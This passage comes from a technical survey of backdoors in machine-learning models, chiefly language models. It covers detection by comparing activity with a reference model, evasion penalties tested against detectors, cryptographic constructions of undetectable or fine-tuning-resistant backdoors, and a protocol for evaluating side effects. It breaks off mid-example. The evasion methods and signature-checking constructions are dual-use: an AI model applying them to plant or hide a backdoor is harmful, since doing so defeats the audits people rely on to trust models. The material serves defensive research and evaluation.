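where rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activity at layer l on prompt x. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those where they still differ.

The extra training removes harmless differences that would otherwise obscure the backdoor. Suppose fine-tuning shifted the suspect model's activity by 5 on every prompt, and the backdoor adds 1 in the same direction on triggered prompts. The suspect model then differs from the public model by 5 on clean prompts and 6 on triggered ones. If the extra training removes 4.9 of the shared shift, those gaps shrink to 0.1 and 1.1.

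Haselhorst and colleagues score each prompt by the L2 distance between the two models' activity, or by one minus its cosine similarity, summed over the layers. Both scores use the last token of the prompt, so the suspect model doesn't have to generate an answer. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model with no information about the backdoors wrote the prompts, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers.

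The table shows the cosine results for eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. A z-score is how many standard deviations a group's average score is above the average for ordinary prompts. Ranking quality is 1 when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | z, triggered prompts | z, near-trigger prompts | Ranking quality | Random ranking |
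|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic advances | Emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant | A federal job and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Hostile message | A fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful compliance (BEEAR-5) | Lines from Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
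| Harmful compliance (Trojan 3) | A memorised suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Harmful compliance (Trojan 5) | A memorised suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Triggered prompts stood out in every model, but an auditor wouldn't have them. The auditor would instead read the highest-scoring groups of prompts and look for a pattern. For the first backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession had a z-score of about 6, although they did not activate it. For the political backdoor, questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3, which pointed to the two halves of the trigger.

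Near-trigger prompts did not stand out for the sexist and romantic backdoors. Those rankings were good because the 518 prompt groups included racist remarks and accounts of bereavement, which match the triggers themselves. An auditor without such groups might have found nothing.

Triggers without meaning are even harder to find, because a memorised string has no related subjects for an auditor to come across by chance. For the two models with suffixes of this kind as triggers, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This suggests that someone tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. The public comparison model was a separately trained chat model, and two such models often differ on harmful requests even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues had no formal way to separate that difference from tampering.

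They did check that the high scores were specific to each backdoor. One model's ranking was usually no better than chance at identifying the groups relevant to another model's backdoor. However, they report no false-alarm rate for fine-tuned models without hidden behaviour. Their threshold flags the top 5% of scores, so it would flag about 26 of the 518 groups even in an ordinary model.

Ranking quality also depends on the choice of public model. For the sexist and romantic backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B, starting from a Llama model lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.40, although triggered prompts still had z-scores of 3 to 4.

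### An attacker who penalises the difference

Haselhorst and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the method. The defender's reference doesn't exist yet, so the attacker keeps the suspect's activity close to that of the public model, cₗ(x):

total loss = backdoor loss + λ × (average over a penalty set of Σₗ ‖sₗ(x) − cₗ(x)‖²)

This was tried on the Harry Potter backdoor with two penalty sets, neither of which contained triggered prompts. One contained only near-trigger prompts, and the other also included ordinary instructions. The z-scores and ranks below are for the group of near-trigger prompts about Harry Potter.

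| Penalty set | λ | Correct activation | False activation | z | Rank of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Near-trigger | 10 | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Near-trigger | 25 | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Near-trigger | 50 | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Near-trigger and ordinary | 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Near-trigger and ordinary | 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Near-trigger and ordinary | 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

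The penalty made the backdoor less reliable and, as a new side effect, made it leak. This happened without any penalty on triggered prompts, so restricting activity only on clean inputs can still harm the backdoor. This is probably because the near-trigger prompts share most of their content with the triggered ones. The network had to change its activity on triggered prompts but not on near-trigger ones, and only the user's tone distinguished the two.

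Haselhorst and colleagues show that suppressing the signal weakens the backdoor, but their conclusion that an attacker cannot suppress it without sacrificing the backdoor is too strong. With λ at 10 and the larger penalty set, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, where an auditor reading the top ten would miss it, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That could be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

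The test covered one backdoor, with a single run at each setting. The weakest penalty tested halved the backdoor's reliability, so the effect of a lighter one is unknown. The starting z-score of 3.24 also matches the one reported for this group with the L2 score. The cosine score was about 6, and the table doesn't show how far it would have fallen.

### A penalty on triggered outputs

In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty on the triggered inputs themselves, although the penalty compares outputs, not internal activity. Their detector, BEAT, checks each input as it arrives by adding it to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, then sampling the start of the answer ten times. If the input contains the trigger, the model tends to stop refusing, and the answers change.

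In their main tests, the average AUROC was 99.6%. Here AUROC is the probability that BEAT scores a random triggered input above a random untriggered one. To attack BEAT, they minimised

total loss = backdoor loss + λ × Σ KL(backdoored‖clean), summed over triggered inputs

No choice of weights can avoid a conflict between these two terms, because both depend on the probability q that the backdoored model complies with a triggered request. Suppose the clean model would comply 1% of the time and the backdoor loss is −ln q. The total loss is then lowest when q is 99.6% for λ = 0.1, 28% for λ = 1 and 6% for λ = 10.

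The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow the same pattern:

| λ | ASR | BEAT's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.69% |
| 1 | 27% | 98.70% |
| 10 | 20% | 92.73% |
| 100 | 15% | 79.95% |

Without the penalty, the AUROC was 99.84%. The attack therefore lost most of its effectiveness before it became much harder to detect. The AUROC may have fallen partly because the backdoor failed, since a trigger with no effect gives BEAT nothing to detect. But BEAT also detected triggers that failed to produce compliance. If it had caught only the 20% of triggered inputs on which the attack worked at λ = 10, and performed at chance on the rest, its AUROC would have been 60%.

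The penalty may have been less effective because it was applied to triggered inputs by themselves, whereas BEAT joins each input to another request. When the attacker knew that request in advance and trained against it, the AUROC fell to 43%. Yi and colleagues consider this scenario unrealistic, since a defender can keep the request secret and change it. Another attack reduced the AUROC to 47% when BEAT read only the first ten tokens of each answer, but reading 50 restored it to 96%.

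### Matching the clean model's activity on clean inputs

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the milder kind of penalty in a sweep of roughly 800 backdoored language models. They trained what they call ghost backdoors with an ordinary loss on triggered examples and two penalties on clean ones. One penalty kept activity in the first half of the layers close to the base model's, and the other was a KL penalty on the outputs. They used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two kinds of trigger and two hidden behaviours.

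Backdoors that made the model's answers strongly negative often still worked with the penalties. Across all models except the 8-billion-parameter one, they worked on about 68% of triggered inputs and appeared on about 3% of clean ones. Backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly failed, with an average attack success rate of about 9%, compared with about 39% without the penalties.

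These averages exaggerate the difference between the two behaviours, because only the second includes the 8-billion-parameter model, on which every attack failed. Without that model, the averages are still far apart, at about 68% and 12%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that matching clean activity conflicts with the internal change needed to turn off refusal.

The penalties caused far more damage to the 8-billion-parameter model than they were meant to prevent. Its score fell from about 55% to 23% on one benchmark and from about 78% to 25% on another, roughly what guessing would give. An auditor would notice this immediately. An attacker might avoid the collapse by adjusting the training settings, which had worked for some smaller models.

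The surviving backdoors are evidence that an attack can be strong despite a penalty on clean inputs. Hughes and colleagues report no detector scores for the ghost models, so it is unclear whether the penalties hid the backdoors. A detector that examines triggered inputs might still work well, since neither penalty covered those inputs.

Hiding a backdoor from some internal checks may not require penalties on the model's internal activity. In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues compared the strength of the internal refusal signal in models with and without a backdoor. These models had no such penalty, yet the difference was too small to be useful for detection.

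Behavioural tests gave the defenders more evidence. The backdoored models' average benchmark scores differed by at most about 2.5% from those of controls fine-tuned on the same clean data, but their TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10 points. Backdoors that turned off refusal lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that changed sentiment raised it.

Hughes and colleagues also tried about 24,000 random tokens as possible triggers, along with the real one. The real trigger had the highest ASR in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. In one model meant to refuse harmful requests, the median random token had an ASR of 53%. An auditor who saw such a result would have good reason to reject the model, even without ever finding the trigger.

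### Backdoors that escape some detectors and still work

Some attacks have hidden their internal activity without becoming visibly less effective. In 2022, *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* described attacks on image classifiers that made triggered and clean images harder to tell apart by the model's internal activity, while keeping a high attack success rate and nearly the same clean accuracy.

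Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report a similar result for a language model. They trained Gemma-2-2B with an extra loss that made its internal activity on triggered and clean inputs harder to tell apart. In tests, the backdoor activated on every triggered input and never on a clean one. The table compares this model with two trained without the extra loss, one with a fixed trigger and one that had to infer the user's job from a short biography. The first four detectors in the table use internal activity.

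| Detector | AUROC, fixed trigger | AUROC, inferred trigger | AUROC, hidden activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 94.3% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 95.3% | 58.1% | 85.3% |
| TED | 97.2% | 76.1% | 91.0% |
| Autoencoder | 95.6% | 45.4% | 36.5% |
| Functional attribution | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |

The extra loss only required the activity on triggered inputs to resemble the activity on clean inputs in general, not to match what a clean model would produce on the same triggered inputs. This leaves the network more room to carry the backdoor's signal. Three of the four activity-based detectors did even worse on the inferred trigger, although nothing had been done to hide its activity. An attacker may therefore gain more from a complicated trigger than from the extra loss.

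Functional attribution, the researchers' own detector, makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the loss on the model's answer to each input changes. It doesn't measure internal activity. For an ordinary input, the loss tends to rise and fall with the losses on a set of trusted inputs. A backdoor with few side effects has to rely on weights that hardly affect clean inputs, so the loss on a triggered input moves differently. If the losses on the trusted inputs depended on one weight and the loss on the triggered input on another, changing the two weights independently would give a correlation of zero between them.

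Choosing weights that limit side effects therefore helps this detector. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested only one model with hidden activity, and its attacker had not trained it to evade functional attribution. Functional attribution also needs trusted inputs and far more computation than an activity-based check. They suggest first running a low-compute activity monitor with a low threshold, then applying functional attribution to the inputs it flags.

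*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) also found that hiding a backdoor from one internal check made it visible to another, but did not claim that this trade-off is unavoidable.

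## What proofs say about undetectable backdoors

The attacks described so far all had measurable side effects, left traces in the weights, or escaped only the tests that researchers tried. These results don't show whether a better attacker could avoid detection altogether. Researchers can use cryptography to help answer this, by proving that no efficient test, including any not yet invented, will find a difference. The proofs depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

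### A backdoor that checks a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key, but it is infeasible to forge a signature without the signing key.

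The attacker treats each input as a message w, a bit y for the desired answer, and a possible signature σ. The backdoored model contains the verification key and works as follows:

- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output the answer y
- otherwise, output whatever the clean model would

To get a loan approved, for example, the attacker could sign the application and hide the signature in the least significant digits of its numbers.

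The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who could efficiently find an input on which they differ could also forge signatures, which a secure scheme rules out. This holds even if the auditor can read all the weights, because the weights contain only the verification key, not the signing key.

Random testing won't find such an input either. In a simpler version of the construction, the model checks for a secret pattern of n bits instead of a signature, and a random input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 128, that is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. But anyone who reads this version's weights can learn the pattern and use it.

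A backdoor can therefore avoid side effects in principle. The backdoored and clean models give identical outputs on every input that someone without the signing key can find, so the KL divergence between them is zero on those inputs. Near-trigger inputs do not activate the backdoor, because an almost correct signature is still invalid. A defender who sees some triggered inputs can't use them to create new ones, because each signature is valid for only one message.

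The proof covers only the model's behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues made no effort to hide the signature checker, and acknowledge that someone who can inspect the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. They show that a network only four layers deep can check some signatures, and suggest that such a network would look fairly natural, but they don't prove that an auditor would miss it.

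### What "undetectable" means formally

Suppose an auditor's algorithm receives a model from either an honest training procedure or the attacker's, and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

|P(outputs 1 for a backdoored model) − P(outputs 1 for an honest model)|

A backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the security parameter n grows. For black-box undetectability, the algorithm can only query the model, while for white-box undetectability it also sees every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes white-box undetectability as a strictly stronger guarantee.

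The definition of undetectability compares two training procedures, not a backdoored model with its own clean original. A white-box undetectable backdoor can therefore change as many answers as retraining with a new random seed would. The guarantee also doesn't apply to an auditor who has the exact clean model and can compare the weights.

### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. The first uses random Fourier features. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input and g and b are random. Training sets only the weights that combine the units' outputs, and the sign of the weighted sum gives the class.

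The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to an odd multiple of ½. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every unit's output. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the unit outputs 0.81. If g·k is 2.5, adding k raises the sum to 2.6 and changes the output to −0.81. Suppose a second unit's output changes from −0.30 to 0.30, and the output weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted total changes from 0.25 to −0.25, which reverses the classification.

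Anyone who knows k can easily check for this pattern. Without k, telling the backdoored g's from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe finding such vectors is hard even for quantum computers.

The second kind of network uses ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Its weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Finding that direction is called the sparse PCA problem. It is assumed to be hard because planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph, is assumed to be hard.

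In both cases, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could verify every step of training and still receive a backdoored model. But the lattice-based backdoor gives the attacker little power that others can't also get. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the backdoor.

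### Do the cryptographic results of 2026 break these assumptions?

No result published in 2026 appears to break these backdoors. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme, but the signature backdoor works with any secure scheme, so an attacker could use a different one. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

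In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The model's algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so it doesn't rule out one-way functions. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is also no better than exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

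An Anthropic model then found a much faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which many practical systems use. CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. The random-feature backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, so this algorithm does not break its proof.

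Some uncertainty remains because Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to other weaknesses they found. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that these weaknesses are separate from the lattice results and that, as of 5 December, there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use.

### When a defender can recognise the trigger

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

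1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

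The attacker has to choose f before knowing the trigger x\*. Otherwise, they could start with a function that already behaved oddly on x\* and remove the oddity, and the clean and backdoored functions would look alike.

Here ε measures side effects. A smaller ε helps the defender because the attacker must find a function that agrees with f almost everywhere but not on x\*, and such a function tends to be unusual for its class.

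With unlimited computation, the defender can exploit this by learning a new function from random examples labelled by the suspect model and using it to predict the answer for the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most predictions differ from the model's answer. Each set of examples has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs, but large enough to learn from.

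The number of examples needed depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Suppose the VC dimension is 100. If ε is one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 examples, and the defender's error rate is provably at most about 0.15%. If ε is one in 10,000, each sample can contain only 2,000 examples, and the limit rises to 15%. In general, reliable defence is possible only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so for a large model the guarantee covers only backdoors that alter an extremely small share of inputs.

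This defence can also take exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use it to make the defence efficient. But some classes are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input until it reaches an answer. The defender can count those questions. To alter at most one in a trillion uniformly random inputs, the attacker needs a path of at least 20 questions in either the clean or the backdoored tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs follow a path that long, so a long path is suspicious.

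For general programs, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two that behave identically. Christiano and colleagues use it to hide a change to a program's answer on a single input. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always detect the trigger, but an efficient one could barely do better than guessing. A defender who had the secret key used to build the program could easily detect it, so records of how a model was made can reveal a backdoor hidden in the finished model.

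### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. This approach comes from older work on correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is 82 even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

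A similar method works for a model that predicts a quantity close to a linear function of its inputs. Suppose the correct rule is 3x + 2, but the attacker has made the model output −50 at x = 10. The model outputs 14 at x = 4 and 20 at x = 6, and extending the line through these points to x = 10 gives the correct answer, 32. The full method does this with many random pairs of points and takes the median. It needs no new labelled data, but it can multiply small errors by a factor proportional to the number of input variables. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give related methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no variables, including shallow decision trees.

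These guarantees hold regardless of how the attacker built the model. They hold only if the model is accurate on average, which the user can check, and the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Nobody has shown that good answers to ordinary language prompts have such a structure.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs. This defence works only if the noise is much larger than the trigger, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger. An attacker targeting one input can also defeat the defence by corrupting the model's answers on all nearby inputs.

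### Larger networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The first layer must compress the input using random weights that training never changes, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the auditor's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so compressing a million numbers to 100 would limit the advantage to about 1%.

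The backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, but it does not let the attacker choose a label. Networks of this kind that have no backdoor also contain such pairs, but finding one is infeasible without the secret. The attacker's advantage is knowing such a pair, so the weights may contain nothing abnormal for an auditor to find.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes an attack on pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack adds a signal to the final layers and hides it with random noise. A proof based on sparse PCA shows that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from the original model with only noise added.

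The attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If noise alone does not change the model's predictions, as the proof assumes, then the hidden signal caused the loss, and an auditor could detect the larger losses by measuring accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become very wide, but it shows that the theorem may guarantee little for a real network.

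In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues proposed a white-box undetectable backdoor for language models using indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical and point out that even the honest models in that proof must contain obfuscated circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a different design that builds cryptographic circuits into a transformer's weights. No efficient auditor can activate that backdoor, even after reading the weights, but the design is not fully white-box undetectable.

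### What this means for a trained transformer

The signature construction shows that a model may contain a backdoor no matter how closely its clean behaviour matches the original's. It does not show that backdoors made by fine-tuning or weight editing are undetectable, and the detectors that succeeded by reading parameters do not contradict it. None of the white-box proofs covers language models trained in the ordinary way, because these models have no untouched random layers or obfuscated circuits in which to hide a backdoor.

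The signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning. The checker rejects every input the user can produce, so in most natural designs its weights receive no gradient and do not change. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that running three copies of any network and taking a majority vote makes it immune to gradient descent. Changing any one weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. But if an attacker did this to a whole model, fine-tuning would have no effect, which a user would soon notice. Whether the white-box backdoors in random features can survive further training is an open question.

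The persistence proof covers only changes driven by gradients of the model's outputs. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks weights, could still damage the checker. Pruning could also disable it. If a single unit signals a valid signature, that unit never activates on ordinary data, so a defender who removes inactive units might remove the backdoor without detecting it.

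## How to test a claim that a backdoor has no side effects

An evaluator can put an upper limit on how often a backdoored model differs from the clean one on a stated kind of input, and can check whether harmless training would have caused as much difference. No test can show that the two models match on every clean input. The steps below are in their usual order, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

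### Establish what the attacker controlled

The evaluator should first find out what the attacker could change, which clean data the attacker had, and how the attacker chose the final model. If training penalised changes in behaviour on certain inputs, those inputs are the most likely to look unchanged, so they are a poor test. If the attacker trained 20 models and released the one with the best test scores, those scores are also biased upward.

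A paper's experiments may not match its description of the attacker. The Neurotoxin experiments, for example, used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

### Obtain the clean model and harmless controls

Comparing a backdoored model with the clean model shows how much behaviour has changed, and a control trained in the same way without the poison shows how much of that change would have happened anyway. The control's training has to match the backdoored model's closely. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) examined BackdoorBench, a benchmark for attacks and defences on image classifiers, and found that the settings for three of its sixteen attacks scheduled the first cut in the learning rate for the end of training, so the rate never fell. Changing the schedule for one of these attacks, WaNet, raised the accuracy of its control models from 91.50% to 94.18%. An evaluator who compared a WaNet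 model with an ordinary clean one could therefore blame the backdoor for a 2.7-point loss that the schedule caused.

Matched controls also gave Xu and colleagues a direct measure of one side effect. Poisoning a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images with a BadNets trigger lowered clean accuracy by 2.06 points on average over 11 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.90 to 2.23. (The software does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so the controls contained ten poisoned images, too few to implant a working backdoor.)

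The number of controls also matters because harmless runs differ. With five controls, a harmless suspect model still has a one-in-six chance of differing from the clean model more than every control does. Lowering that chance to one in 20 takes 19 controls, which few evaluators could afford for a large language model. With fewer controls, an unusually large difference is a reason to investigate further.

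### Measure agreement on new inputs

The evaluator then runs the suspect model, the clean model and the controls on the same inputs, and records which answers differ and by how much. None of these inputs should come from the attacker's clean data, and some should be of a different kind from that data, such as code or text in another language.

Testers should also break down the results by class or topic. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) studied models after attempts to remove a backdoor, but averages also hide damage caused by adding one. In one CIFAR-100 classifier, overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points while accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains elsewhere can cancel.

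Looking at the worst of many classes can also exaggerate damage. Suppose each class has 100 test images, and harmless retraining changes whether the model classifies ten of them correctly, with gains as likely as losses. The net change in a class then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the worst of 100 classes would typically fall by about 8 points by chance alone. The evaluator should therefore compare the suspect model's worst class with the worst class in each control.

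### Decide how many inputs to test

If two models disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large. A single disagreement raises the bound by roughly half.

| Independent prompts | Upper bound, no disagreements | Upper bound, one disagreement |
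|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Even harmless models disagree on some inputs, so the evaluator usually has to compare two disagreement rates. An 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 7% from a normal rate of 5% requires about 2,200 inputs per model, though fewer may be enough when every model gets the same inputs. Using more inputs does not make up for having too few controls, because it does not reduce the variation between training runs.

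Counting tokens instead of prompts makes a test look much larger than it is. Eight prompts of 100 tokens contain 800 tokens, which would give an upper bound of 0.4% if the tokens were independent. But tokens in the same prompt share a topic and most of their context, so the models tend to agree or disagree on many of them together. A standard correction divides the token count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tokens per prompt and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same prompt. If ρ is 0.1, the 800 tokens count as about 73 independent ones and the bound is about 4%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 16 and the bound is about 17%.

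A sample with no disagreements cannot be used to estimate ρ, so it is safer to count each prompt once. Tanveer reports 100% agreement for Phi-2, but that figure pools token positions from eight prompts, so the number of positions does not make it stronger evidence about other prompts. Prompts written from one template can be almost as closely related as tokens in one prompt.

No random sample of practical size can rule out a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one of every billion ordinary prompts, the chance that 3,000 random prompts include it is about three in a million. Such a sample can still support a claim about side effects on clean inputs, but not a claim that the model has no backdoor. Rare kinds of clean input need their own samples, because 3,000 random prompts may include only a few examples of each.

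### Test near-trigger inputs

A backdoor may activate on inputs that resemble the trigger even if it never activates on ordinary ones. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors with one-word triggers falsely activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, depending on the model, and those with five-word triggers on 0.1%. Few of these queries are likely to resemble a trigger, so the rate could be much higher on inputs that do.

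An evaluator who knows the trigger can change one or two parts of it at a time and check whether the backdoor still activates. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) describes this test on models that generate DNA sequences. Their backdoors also activated when the trigger contained one or two random mutations. For a trigger defined by a range, the most informative inputs are just outside that range. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a spatial relationship between two objects in a video. The backdoor activated wrongly in 0.47% to 3.92% of cases, and in the video examined most closely, the errors occurred near the edge of the permitted range.

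The results also depend on the clean training data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested a backdoor triggered by sunglasses in models that identify people. Only one of 15 new pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. But three people in the clean training data wore glasses. When the researchers removed them and retrained, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. So an evaluator can't assume that a trigger with little leakage in one model will have little in another.

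An evaluator who does not know the trigger can try rare tokens and examine inputs similar to those on which the clean and backdoored models differ most. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the backdoor does not change behaviour on inputs without the trigger.

### Compare weights and internal activity

Models with similar outputs can still differ in their weights or internal activity, so an evaluator with access should compare these too. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the trigger's visibility, the model's internal activity and the traces in its weights for ten attacks on image classifiers. No attack did best on all three. Less visible triggers were weakly associated with larger traces in the weights (average rank correlation −0.28).

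Averaging over channels can hide a backdoor that another statistic shows clearly. The DFBA attack puts its backdoor in a single channel of each layer. On CIFAR-10, a measure of how strongly the trigger changes a layer's activity was 413 for DFBA and no more than 14.3 for any other attack. A measure averaged over all the channels in the last convolutional layer was only 10.2 for DFBA, lower than the 16.2 for BadNets. Evaluators should therefore report the largest values as well as the average. Tajalli and colleagues could not apply their weight measures to transformers because those measures are defined for convolutional channels.

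The controls should go through the same checks, because harmless fine-tuning can also produce large differences.

### Repeat after fine-tuning, quantisation and noise

Users often fine-tune a model or quantise it (store its weights in fewer bits). The evaluator should do the same to the suspect model, the clean model and the controls, then repeat the behavioural tests. Adding noise to the weights is another way to check for dormant behaviour.

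Whether a backdoor appears to persist can depend on the defence used to test it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 clean images. This removed the backdoor from the model trained from scratch and weakened it in the one that had been fine-tuned from the clean model. It did not remove the backdoor from the model trained with an anchoring loss, which behaved most like the clean model. But a defence that also used another clean model as a teacher almost removed all three backdoors.

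Quantisation can remove a backdoor's behaviour or activate it. Rounding weights to 4 bits removed the exact target output from every working backdoor Tanveer tested this way, but 4-bit rounding also activated the advertising behaviour in one of the FAB models. Backdoors that already failed before rounding don't show whether a backdoor can survive it. Tanveer also converted the rounded weights back to ordinary floating-point numbers. An evaluator should test the format that users will run.

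### Report several values of λ together

Testing a single penalty strength, λ, shows only one of the trade-offs available to the attacker. For each λ, the evaluator should report the ASR, agreement on clean inputs, near-trigger activations, persistence and detector scores, all measured on the same model. Values of λ are not comparable between papers because their effect depends on how each paper scales its losses. It is fairer to compare attacks with similar ASRs.

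A failed attack can look well hidden according to internal measures as well as on clean inputs. Tajalli and colleagues tested BppAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, using a measure of how much internal activity differs between triggered and clean images. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the measure was 1.36 and the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.43%. With 0.3% poisoned, the measure fell to 0.049, but the ASR was only 4.72%.

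However, a weak backdoor does not always look clean. In one test by Haselhorst and colleagues, inputs related to the trigger stood out within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable and often activated on inputs that should not have triggered it. The strength of a detector's signal is therefore no substitute for measuring ASR.

### Three models with the same clean accuracy

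Suppose three backdoored models each have a clean accuracy of 94% and an attack success rate of 98%. The evaluator compares each one with the clean model, trains it further on ordinary data, and runs a detector on it and on 100 harmless controls.

| Model | Inputs on which it disagrees with the clean model | Lifespan | Controls with a lower detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 50 rounds | 99 |
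| B | 3% | 900 rounds | 80 |
| C | 6% | 300 rounds | 55 |

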